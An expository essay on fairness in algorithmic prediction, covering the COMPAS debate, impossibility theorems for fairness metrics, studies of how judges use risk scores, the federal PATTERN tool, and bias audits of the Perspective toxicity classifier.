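Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. The accuracy figures do not show this difference, even when broken down by race, because they count both kinds of error together, and each group's higher rate of one kind is roughly offset by its lower rate of the other.

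ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after controlling for age, sex, criminal record and later recidivism.

### The replies

Northpointe's researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied that ProPublica had used the wrong statistics. Their best argument was that a judge who sees a high score needs to know how often people with such scores are arrested again. This measure, called precision, was nearly equal for Black and white defendants. The false positive rate is calculated among people who were not arrested again, and a judge can't identify them in advance. In a passage quoted by ProPublica, the company therefore said the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* sums up the company's reanalysis by calling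 the scales "equally accurate for blacks and whites".

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp independently defended the score. They tested whether COMPAS was calibrated across races, a standard check for bias in educational and psychological testing, and found that it very nearly was.

| COMPAS category | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
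|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. After Flores and colleagues accounted for score, age and sex, race did not significantly improve the prediction. At every risk level in the table, Black defendants had slightly more new arrests than white defendants with the same label, which is the opposite of what ProPublica's charge would suggest. COMPAS therefore did not overstate Black defendants' risk of arrest.

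Flores and colleagues were right to criticize some of ProPublica's other statistics. A higher average score for one group is not evidence of bias if that group also has more new arrests. ProPublica also reported that COMPAS worked differently for the two races, but it based this on a result that missed the usual standard of statistical significance in a sample of more than 10,000.

Two of their objections are weaker. They objected that ProPublica tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using the scales on people awaiting trial, so this is mainly a criticism of the county. They also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. When they counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank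 from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio between the two rates grew from about two to nearly three.

Flores and colleagues did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They worried that officials would give up on risk scores and return to unaided judgement, which might be more biased. Whether it is depends on how judges decide with and without a score, which the Broward data cannot show.

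### Why both sets of figures were correct

The two sides were describing the same table of outcomes. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives the equation that connects their figures.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. It has *pN* recidivists. A tool with false negative rate FNR correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* people are non-recidivists, and the tool wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR of those, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision, or PPV, is the correct share of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore:

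(1 − *p*)*N* × FPR = *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both.

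| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivists | 500 | 400 |
| Correct flags (60% of recidivists) | 300 | 240 |
| All flags, at a precision of 0.6 | 500 | 400 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 160 |
| Non-recidivists | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 160/600 = 0.27 |

The tool identifies the same share of recidivists in both groups, and its flags are correct equally often. But the first group has more wrong flags and fewer non-recidivists, so a larger share of its non-recidivists are wrongly flagged.

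In Broward County, the recidivism rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal precision for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates of some kind, but the gap did not have to be as large as the one ProPublica found. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a much larger share of white recidivists.

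Chouldechova's result concerns a yes or no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, the scores match how often people turn out to be recidivists.
- Balance for the negative class: non-recidivists have the same average score in both groups.
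- Balance for the positive class: recidivists have the same average score in both groups.

No method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. When scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. If its non-recidivists have an average score of *x* and its recidivists an average of *y*, then *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different values of *p*, the equation can hold in both only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, meaning that every non-recidivist scores 0% and every recidivist scores 100%.

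Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. A parole board that estimated risks by discussion, without a computer, would face the same conflict.

### Choosing a metric

These results weaken ProPublica's inference more than its findings. Unequal false positive rates do not by themselves show a defect in COMPAS, because any tool of similar accuracy that was equally precise for both groups would have produced unequal errors on the same data. The results also weaken Northpointe's defence. Equal precision means that a high score indicates about the same risk for both groups, but a tool with equal precision can still treat people who would not have reoffended very unequally.

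The mathematics doesn't determine which measure a court should equalise. Chouldechova considers three options. A developer could equalise precision and the false positive rates, but in Broward the false negative rate for Black defendants would then have to rise from 28% to about 70%. A developer could also equalise precision and the false negative rates, but the false positive rates would then differ. The third option is to let precision differ between groups, for example by using different cutoffs, which Chouldechova thinks may sometimes be best. Even a small difference in precision lets a developer bring the error rates much closer together.

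But different cutoffs would give a "high risk" label different meanings for Black and white defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a decision-maker would then have an incentive to treat people with the same label differently depending on their group. Different cutoffs also face a legal obstacle at sentencing, because defendants have a right not to be sentenced on the basis of race, as Roggensack notes in her opinion in Loomis.

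What the score is for should matter more to the choice than any general theory of fairness. Suppose that everyone with a medium or high score spends an extra year in jail. At ProPublica's error rates, Black non-recidivists would serve on average about two and a half months more than white non-recidivists. If the same score led to a place on a job training scheme, the false positives would be people who got help they did not need, and the white recidivists with low scores would have the stronger complaint. (Either effect also depends on whether judges and officials act on the scores.)

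Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further by arguing against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. One difficulty is that the measure depends on who else is in the group. If Broward police had also arrested 1,000 white people for trivial offences, and all of them had low scores and no later arrest, the false positive rate for white defendants would have fallen from 23% to 14%, even though COMPAS would have treated each of the original defendants the same.

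Calibration has an equally serious weakness, because a score can pass a calibration test and still be unfair. A score that gave every Black defendant a risk of 51% and every white defendant a risk of 39% would be perfectly calibrated on ProPublica's data, but with a cutoff at 50%, it would flag every Black defendant and no white ones.

Better prediction would reduce the conflict. If precision in the worked example rose to 0.9 and the false negative rate fell to 0.1, the false positive rates would drop from 0.40 and 0.27 to 0.10 and 0.07. The choice between metrics matters so much for COMPAS partly because the tool makes many mistakes.

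### Arrests counted as crimes

ProPublica, Northpointe, and Flores and colleagues all measured recidivism by new arrests. Chouldechova warns that this may make all three analyses misleading, because police solve only a minority of crimes. In 2015, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes.

If police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group, even the difference in recorded base rates may partly reflect arrests rather than behavior. Suppose 60% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest five in six of the reoffenders in the first group and two in three in the second. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 40%, the same as in the worked example.

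The Broward data can't show how much of the 12-point difference arose in this way. Flores and colleagues also found a difference in arrests for violent offences (21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants), and such arrests probably depend less than drug arrests on where police patrol. Still, arrest records are not enough to support their description of higher average scores as reflecting "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism".

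### The mistake in ProPublica's file

ProPublica published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in the data by plotting the dates when the county had assessed people.

The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people assessed by 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica applied this cutoff to non-recidivists but kept anyone who was arrested again within two years, even if they were assessed later. This added 998 recidivists to the data. Without them, the two-year recidivism rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

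The mistake doesn't affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from non-recidivists, so ProPublica's comparison of 45% with 23% is still valid. Barenstein found that the false negative rate and overall accuracy hardly change either. Precision, which both sides had quoted, does change. If the false negative rate stays at 37%, overall precision falls from 61% to about 52%. The tool's flags were therefore less reliable than either ProPublica or Northpointe had reported.

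The incompatibility results apply whenever base rates differ, so they do not depend on the inflated figures. But Chouldechova and Flores et al. also used ProPublica's two-year data, so their base rates are too high. Several analyses of the same file can agree and still share its mistake. This mistake was discovered because ProPublica had released its data, whereas nobody outside Northpointe could check the weights in COMPAS.

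### Modest accuracy

ProPublica wrote that COMPAS was "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", because 61% of the people it flagged had a new arrest. That understates the tool's accuracy, since flagging people at random would have been right about 45% of the time, the base rate in the same file. On the other hand, Flores and colleagues called an AUC of 0.71 "strong", though it would be barely satisfactory by the rule of thumb in Northpointe's study.

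COMPAS's overall accuracy is even less impressive once ProPublica's file is corrected. In the original file, COMPAS was correct for about 65% of people, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 55%. With the corrected base rate, those figures become about 66% and 64%. An accuracy in the mid-sixties therefore means little without such a comparison. The score may still help a judge tell one defendant from another, which a blanket prediction cannot do.

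The violence score had the same problem, but worse. Of the 1,986 people it flagged, 389 had a new arrest for a violent offence, a precision of 20%. Its overall accuracy was 70%, whereas predicting that nobody would commit a violent offence would have been 89% accurate.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether people without legal training could predict recidivism as well as COMPAS. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, they gave online volunteers short descriptions of Broward defendants, with seven facts such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and told them after each answer whether they were right. COMPAS was correct for about 65% of the defendants, and the majority vote of a group of 20 volunteers was correct for about 67%. Individual volunteers did slightly worse than COMPAS. The volunteers also made more false positive errors about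 Black defendants than about white defendants, even when the descriptions left out race.

Dressel and Farid then fitted a simple statistical model with only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions. It matched COMPAS, with an accuracy of about 67%.

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018) objected that the comparison of COMPAS with people had "loaded the deck" in favour of the human participants by selecting the relevant facts for them and telling them how they were doing. A judge has to pick out what matters from a long file and rarely learns how a released defendant behaved.

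Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem tested this objection in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results, but the algorithms beat the volunteers in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when the volunteers got no immediate feedback, and the algorithms also beat them when the descriptions contained more information. Dressel and Farid's result therefore holds for their task, but it is poor evidence that judges predict as well as algorithms.

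The reply by Lin and colleagues does not refute the result for the two-input model, because algorithms can predict better than people even if COMPAS predicts no better than a one-line formula. Abrahamson's opinion in Loomis had already cited a 2014 study in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted as well as COMPAS. Some of the 137 questions are for assessing treatment needs, which is a separate task. But for predicting new arrests, courts could have gotten similar accuracy from a formula that any defendant could check, which makes the secrecy much harder to justify.

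### Hidden failure or conflict of values

The figures usually offered for COMPAS could not reveal the racial gap in its error rates. Northpointe had published an AUC for each race, and the two were almost the same. Still, someone could have looked for the gap much earlier. ProPublica notes that a 2006 study of another risk tool found that it wrongly classed 43% of African Americans and 28% of white people as high risk. Yet when ProPublica began its work, a researcher who had reviewed 19 risk tools could find no substantial set of American studies on racial bias in them.

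Whether the gap counts as a failure depends partly on values, and more data will not settle it. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) use an auditing tool to show that ProPublica's and Northpointe's claims both hold, each under its own definition of fairness. They conclude that an audit needs a clear definition from the start. Before a county buys a score to use in detaining people, it should decide how many wrongful detentions it will accept in each group.

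Northpointe was wrong to dismiss the error rates as useless. They may not help a judge with one defendant, but they do help a county decide whether to adopt the tool. "Equally accurate for blacks and whites" was true of precision and AUC, but it misled anyone who took it to mean that mistakes fell equally on both groups. ProPublica's error rates were also correct, but its readers could easily have concluded that Northpointe had built in a bias that it could remove without a tradeoff.

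Wisconsin adopted COMPAS without testing it on its own population, and Broward County assessed people awaiting trial with scales that Northpointe had developed for people on probation or parole. These problems are less publicised, and they can be recognised without a theory of fairness. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* argues that companies should have to prove the validity of such tools before anyone trusts them. Under that rule, neither place could have relied on an AUC measured elsewhere.

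## What happened after courts and prisons adopted risk scores

Even a good local validation study would not have shown Broward County how COMPAS would change its jail population. Such a study checks whether people with higher scores were arrested more often, using cases where the outcome is already known. It doesn't measure how judges use the scores. Even an accurate score won't change a judge's decision if the judge had already guessed the risk, distrusts the score or cares more about something else.

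Someone must also decide how to treat people with each score. A score's AUC is the same whether a state releases everyone rated moderate risk or jails them all.

### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the 12 questions officials used from March 2011. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, the lack of a verified local address added two, and a previous conviction for a violent crime added only one. Up to five points counted as low risk, six to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Judges were told the level but not the number of points.

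In the three months before the law changed, 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail, a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the risk level and made release without money bail the default for low and moderate risk, though a judge could override the default by giving a reason. Before the law, about 290 of every 1,000 defendants were rated low or moderate risk and released without money bail. If judges had always followed the default, that number would have risen to 900 without any improvement in the score.

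In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, compared trends in more than a million Kentucky cases before and after the law. Release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, as The Intercept (2020) reported. Stevenson told the magazine that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

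The release rate rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%. In the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that it would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the default. The shortfall is approximate because the brief gives these rates for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while Stevenson's paper gives them for all defendants. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Many of the people whom judges spared money bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway.

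Missed court dates and new arrests before trial also increased slightly. Supporters of risk scores had hoped that better information would let judges release more people without increasing crime, and Kentucky did not achieve that. But the law changed several things at once, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the score, the default or the duty to give a reason had the effect.

In 2013 Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor checklist that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation had built from about 750,000 cases. According to The Intercept, the switch changed neither the number of people released nor the racial disparities. Three years later, 67 current and former prosecutors still called the state's programme "very effective".

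### The same recommendation, different results by race

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Kentucky calculated risk the same way just before and just after June 2011, but the new recommendation applied only to low- and moderate-risk defendants, so high-risk defendants could serve as a comparison group. Albright also compared defendants just below the 14-point cutoff with those just above it.

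Near the cutoff, the recommendation raised release without money bail by 7.6 percentage points, from a base of 16%. Part of that increase might have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 81% of cases, which reduces the estimated effect to 6.2 points. The 2025 version of Albright's paper therefore reports an increase of 30–40% instead of 50%.

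A simpler check supports the result. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so judges learned nothing new from a "low risk" label. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group.

Albright's explanation is that after June 2011 the recommendation let judges who released a defendant share any blame with the legislature. Judges are more likely to be blamed for releasing someone than for jailing them, because people can see when a released defendant commits a crime but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. The data fit this explanation but do not record judges' motives. In interviews for Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges described using the scores selectively, which gives the explanation some support.

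The recommendation did much less for Black defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in release without money bail due to the recommendation | 17.5 points | 9.4 points |

Before the law, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races without money bail at similar rates. After it, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because a larger share of Black defendants had high scores.

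Most of the difference came from variation among judges. Judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, so white defendants gained more across the state even where individual judges treated both races alike. This fits Stevenson's finding that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends.

Differences between judges may not fully explain the racial gap. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) analysed 383,080 bail decisions about men by 563 judges. Among moderate-risk defendants, a racial gap appeared after the law even between decisions by the same judge in the same month, and differences in charges and criminal history did not explain it. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. This interpretation is plausible,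 but the decisions don't show what the judges were thinking.

A score can be perfectly calibrated for both races and still widen the gap between them if judges act on it more often for one race, so no validation study could have revealed this problem.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Since 2002, Virginia courts have had a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. It recommends diversion, an alternative to prison or jail, for the lowest-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that strictly following the recommendations would have increased the diversion rate by up to 25%, but the rate fell from 34% to 33%. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

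*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores, and shorter ones to those with low scores, after the tool was introduced. But the study found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. The version published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

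Part of the reason is age. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, and Virginia's judges kept doing so. Stevenson told The Intercept that a court concerned only with risk would "lock up all the teenagers and young adults" until they turned 30. A judge who departs from the score for a 19-year-old may therefore understand the risk well but have an aim other than minimizing it.

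Racial disparities did not grow across Virginia as a whole, but they grew in the courts that seemed to use the scores most. The second finding is weaker evidence, because those courts may have differed from the rest in other ways. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the scores and disagreed about whether to use them.

### The trial in Dane County

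Kentucky and Virginia introduced their tools by law, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened without them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial. Officials calculated the PSA for every arrested person in the study but gave it to the judge in only a random share of cases. Any systematic difference between decisions made with and without the PSA must therefore come from giving it to judges.

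Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* and found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was only suggestive evidence that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. It had little effect on racial differences.

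Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). They counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or did not require it from someone who went on to offend. Nobody can observe how a defendant who faced cash bail would have behaved without it. But because cases were assigned at random, the two sets contained the same mix of people on average, so the researchers could compare their error rates without knowing the right answer in each case.

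The PSA did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would have made them less accurate, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

This trial has the strongest design of the four, but it covers one county and a small number of judges. The same judges decided cases with and without the PSA, so the trial would understate the PSA's effect if seeing it in some cases taught them what to look for in the others. The trial also cannot show whether judges disregarded the PSA or had already reached the same conclusions without it.

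| | What supporters expected | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail law | Release rate up 37 points if judges complied | Up 4 points |
| Virginia sentencing | Diversion up by as much as 25% if judges complied | Down from 34% to 33% |
| Dane County trial | More accurate bail decisions | No detectable improvement |

### PATTERN and the duty to retest

The First Step Act of 2018 lets federal prisoners earn time credits by completing programmes. In general, only prisoners the prison service rates as minimum or low risk can use those credits to leave prison early. The Justice Department built a tool called PATTERN to assign the ratings, with separate versions for men and women. The act also requires the department to review and validate the tool every year, publish the results and look for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups.

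When the Justice Department launched PATTERN in July 2019, it reported an AUC of 0.80 for men and 0.79 for women in predicting any reoffending, well above the 0.7 or so for COMPAS. It reported slightly lower AUCs for violent reoffending. In early 2020 the department dropped two items, including age at first conviction, after critics objected to them. That March, before the department had published its first review of the tool in use, the attorney general told prison officials to give prisoners with PATTERN scores in the minimum-risk category priority for release to home confinement during the pandemic.

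The department's December 2021 review disclosed errors in how it had built and scored the tool. National Public Radio (NPR) reported that about 14,000 prisoners were in the wrong risk category. The department replaced the tool with a corrected version, PATTERN 1.3. The earlier version's high AUC had not revealed the errors, because a few misplaced points or a wrong cutoff can move thousands of people between categories while barely changing the overall ranking.

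The same review found that even the corrected version predicted too much general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones, and too little violent reoffending for some minority groups. Separate versions for men and women did not prevent these errors. Black women, for example, reoffended less often than white women with comparable scores. PATTERN therefore fell short on calibration, a measure on which COMPAS had done well.

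In 2022 the department moved the cutoffs between risk levels. It estimated that 36% more Black men and 26% more Black women would qualify as minimum or low risk. The change gave more prisoners a route to early release, but new cutoffs cannot remove a racial difference between prisoners with the same score. In later reviews, the department still found that the scores predicted well overall but over- or underpredicted risk for some groups.

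The duty to retest led the Justice Department to publish evidence against its own tool, PATTERN, and change it, whereas journalists had to request Broward County's records before anyone could check COMPAS. But the reviews mostly repeat the kind of test that PATTERN passed at launch, comparing scores with later arrests and returns to prison. Returns to prison also depend on how strictly officers supervise people after release. The reviews also have no comparison group of similar prisoners assessed without PATTERN, so they cannot show whether it leads to better release decisions than another method would.

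### Whether judges do better without a score

Poor results justify dropping a risk score only if the alternative is better, and unaided judges also make many mistakes. The best-known evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City bail cases. They estimated that following the model could cut crime by released defendants by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42% without increasing crime.

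The researchers could not see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they relied on differences in how many people judges release. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the model to choose which of them would also be jailed, and compared the resulting crime rate with the rate among stricter judges' defendants. The estimate assumes that judges follow the model. It also treats every departure from predicted risk as an error, and Stevenson and Doleac argue that such studies may overstate judges' mistakes if judges are deliberately lenient to young people.

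The New York result is consistent with the one from Dane County, where the PSA alone did worse than the judges. The New York model was trained on local cases and used far more information than the PSA, a nine-factor checklist, so a county that adopts the PSA cannot rely on the model's results.

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compared defendants booked into jail in a large Texas county just before and just after it adopted a risk score. Detention fell, apparently mostly among poor defendants. Violent offending before trial did not rise, though nonviolent offending may have risen slightly. A gradual trend is unlikely to explain the change because the two groups were booked so close together, but the comparison measures the effect of the county's whole new policy, including any instructions officials gave judges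 about using the score.

Albright's results suggest that such instructions strongly affect decisions. Kentucky's recommendation changed decisions even about people who were obviously low risk, so a legislature that wants fewer people in jail might get much of the benefit by changing the default.

The case for using a score to detain someone is weaker. The Intercept reported that in Cook County, Illinois, 99% of released defendants whom the PSA had rated high risk were not charged with a new violent crime, almost the same share as among defendants with lower scores. Judges may have kept the most dangerous high-risk defendants in jail, which would make the score look less useful than it is. Even so, Sandra Mayson, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told The Intercept that risk scores are "really good for aggregate policymaking decisions", such as which kinds of defendants to release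 without a hearing, but cannot identify enough risk in one person to justify detention.

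## Controlled tests of toxicity classifiers

Anyone with access to a toxicity classifier can change one word of a comment and compare the two scores. Researchers have used tests like this to find errors that a high overall AUC had hidden. Many tested Perspective, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in February 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026.

### How Perspective scores a comment

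Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments that crowd workers had rated as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Training adjusts a neural network's weights so that its scores match the ratings as closely as possible. The network can use any pattern in the text that improves the match, including words that are common in abuse but harmless in themselves.

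Developers test a toxicity classifier on rated comments that they kept out of the training data. These comments usually come from the same websites and the same kind of raters as the training data, so a misleading pattern in the training data is probably in the test data too, and a model that relies on it scores higher. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported an AUC of 0.960 for a Jigsaw classifier on held-out Wikipedia comments. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reported a score of 0.974 out of 1 for the existing English service on comments from its own traffic.

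Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a question to Unitary, which develops a similar open model, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader will perceive a comment as toxic. A comment that scores 0.9 therefore isn't necessarily more abusive than one that scores 0.6. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), the score isn't a reliable probability either, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic. Even if exactly 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in that set were toxic, only about 17% of comments with that score would be toxic on a website where 8% of all comments are.

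Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests three uses for Perspective: warning people about their own comments, helping moderators with their reviews and letting readers filter what they see. OODA Loop recounts that The New York Times announced in June 2017 that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year. By February 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 research papers by how they used Perspective and found 29 that filtered training text with it and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

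Hartmann and colleagues attribute Perspective's spread to its price, speed and ease of use, the reputations of Google and Wikimedia, and its existing use by other researchers. There is little sign that these users chose Perspective because of its high AUC, which probably reassured them more than it persuaded them.

### Identity words

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* says that Jigsaw's toxicity model did well on the test data and that the team had also audited the raters' labels. Users later found the model's best-known fault, which was that it gave high scores to harmless comments that named a group. A tutorial for Google's TensorFlow software lists scores of 0.51 for "I am a lesbian" and 0.2 for "I am a man". Slides from Jigsaw show a score of 0.82 for a sentence announcing the start of a gay and lesbian film festival.

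Dixon and colleagues, all at Jigsaw, traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. So even if the raters labeled every comment correctly, a model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would be right more often than not on this data.

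To measure the fault, the researchers wrote template sentences and inserted about 50 identity words into each. "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever word is inserted, and "I hate all [group]" is always toxic. Any difference in scores within a template must therefore come from the identity word. The full set had 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

To repair the classifier, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, enough to bring each word's share of toxic examples down to the average. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages to check whether any extra text would have helped.

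| | Original model | Random passages added | Passages with identity words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Differences between identity words in false positive rate (summed) | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |

The repair reduced the differences in false positive rates by 29%, which left most of the problem in place. The original model had a slightly higher AUC on ordinary comments than the repaired one, so a team comparing them only on that metric would have had no reason to prefer the repaired model.

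### Subgroup AUC

False positive rates depend on the threshold, which each website sets for itself. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed three versions of the AUC, each calculated on only some of the comments. The "background" is every comment that doesn't mention the group in question.

- Subgroup AUC: how often a toxic comment that mentions the group scores higher than a harmless one that also mentions it.
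- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative): how often a toxic background comment scores higher than a harmless comment that mentions the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group are likely to become false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive): how often a toxic comment that mentions the group scores higher than a harmless background comment. A low value means that abuse of the group is likely to go unnoticed.

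These measures can differ considerably from the overall AUC. In an invented example, a website has 1,000 comments, of which 80 are toxic and 30 mention a particular group.

| | Number of comments | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, background | 900 | 0.1 |
| Toxic, background | 70 | 0.7 |
| Harmless, mentions the group | 20 | 0.8 |
| Toxic, mentions the group | 10 | 0.9 |

The classifier misorders only 70 × 20 = 1,400 of the 80 × 920 = 73,600 possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment, so its overall AUC is 0.98. The subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1. But the BPSN AUC is 0, because every harmless comment about the group scores higher than every toxic background comment. If the website sets its threshold low enough to catch all 70 toxic background comments, it will also flag all 20 harmless comments about the group, though the overall false positive rate would still be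 only 2%.

Perspective's first version had a milder form of this problem. On the template sentences, Borkan and colleagues found a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual" and 0.57 for "gay", although the subgroup AUC was 0.98 for both. A harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" therefore scored as more toxic than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. By the sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained with the added harmless text, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay".

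The researchers also tested both versions on a new collection of 1.8 million real comments. People had labelled 450,000 of these for the groups they mentioned. The sixth version did better on short comments, where the original fault had been worst, but about the same across comments of all lengths. Results did not improve for short comments about Black and Asian people, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text about those groups. Developers of face analysis software may likewise have fixed only what outsiders had tested.

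### Dialect

Adding harmless text works only if the raters' labels are right. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined whether raters misjudge African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans though not limited to them. They took two collections of tweets on which many researchers had trained classifiers and used a statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words.

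Raters were more likely to label tweets in African American English as toxic. The dialect had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. These correlations alone don't show that the raters were wrong, because the researchers who built the collections did not sample tweets at random. The first team, for example, searched for words from a list of hate speech terms.

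Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets.

| Training data | Dialect of tweet | Accuracy | Wrongly labelled offensive or abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| First collection | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Second collection | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Second collection | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

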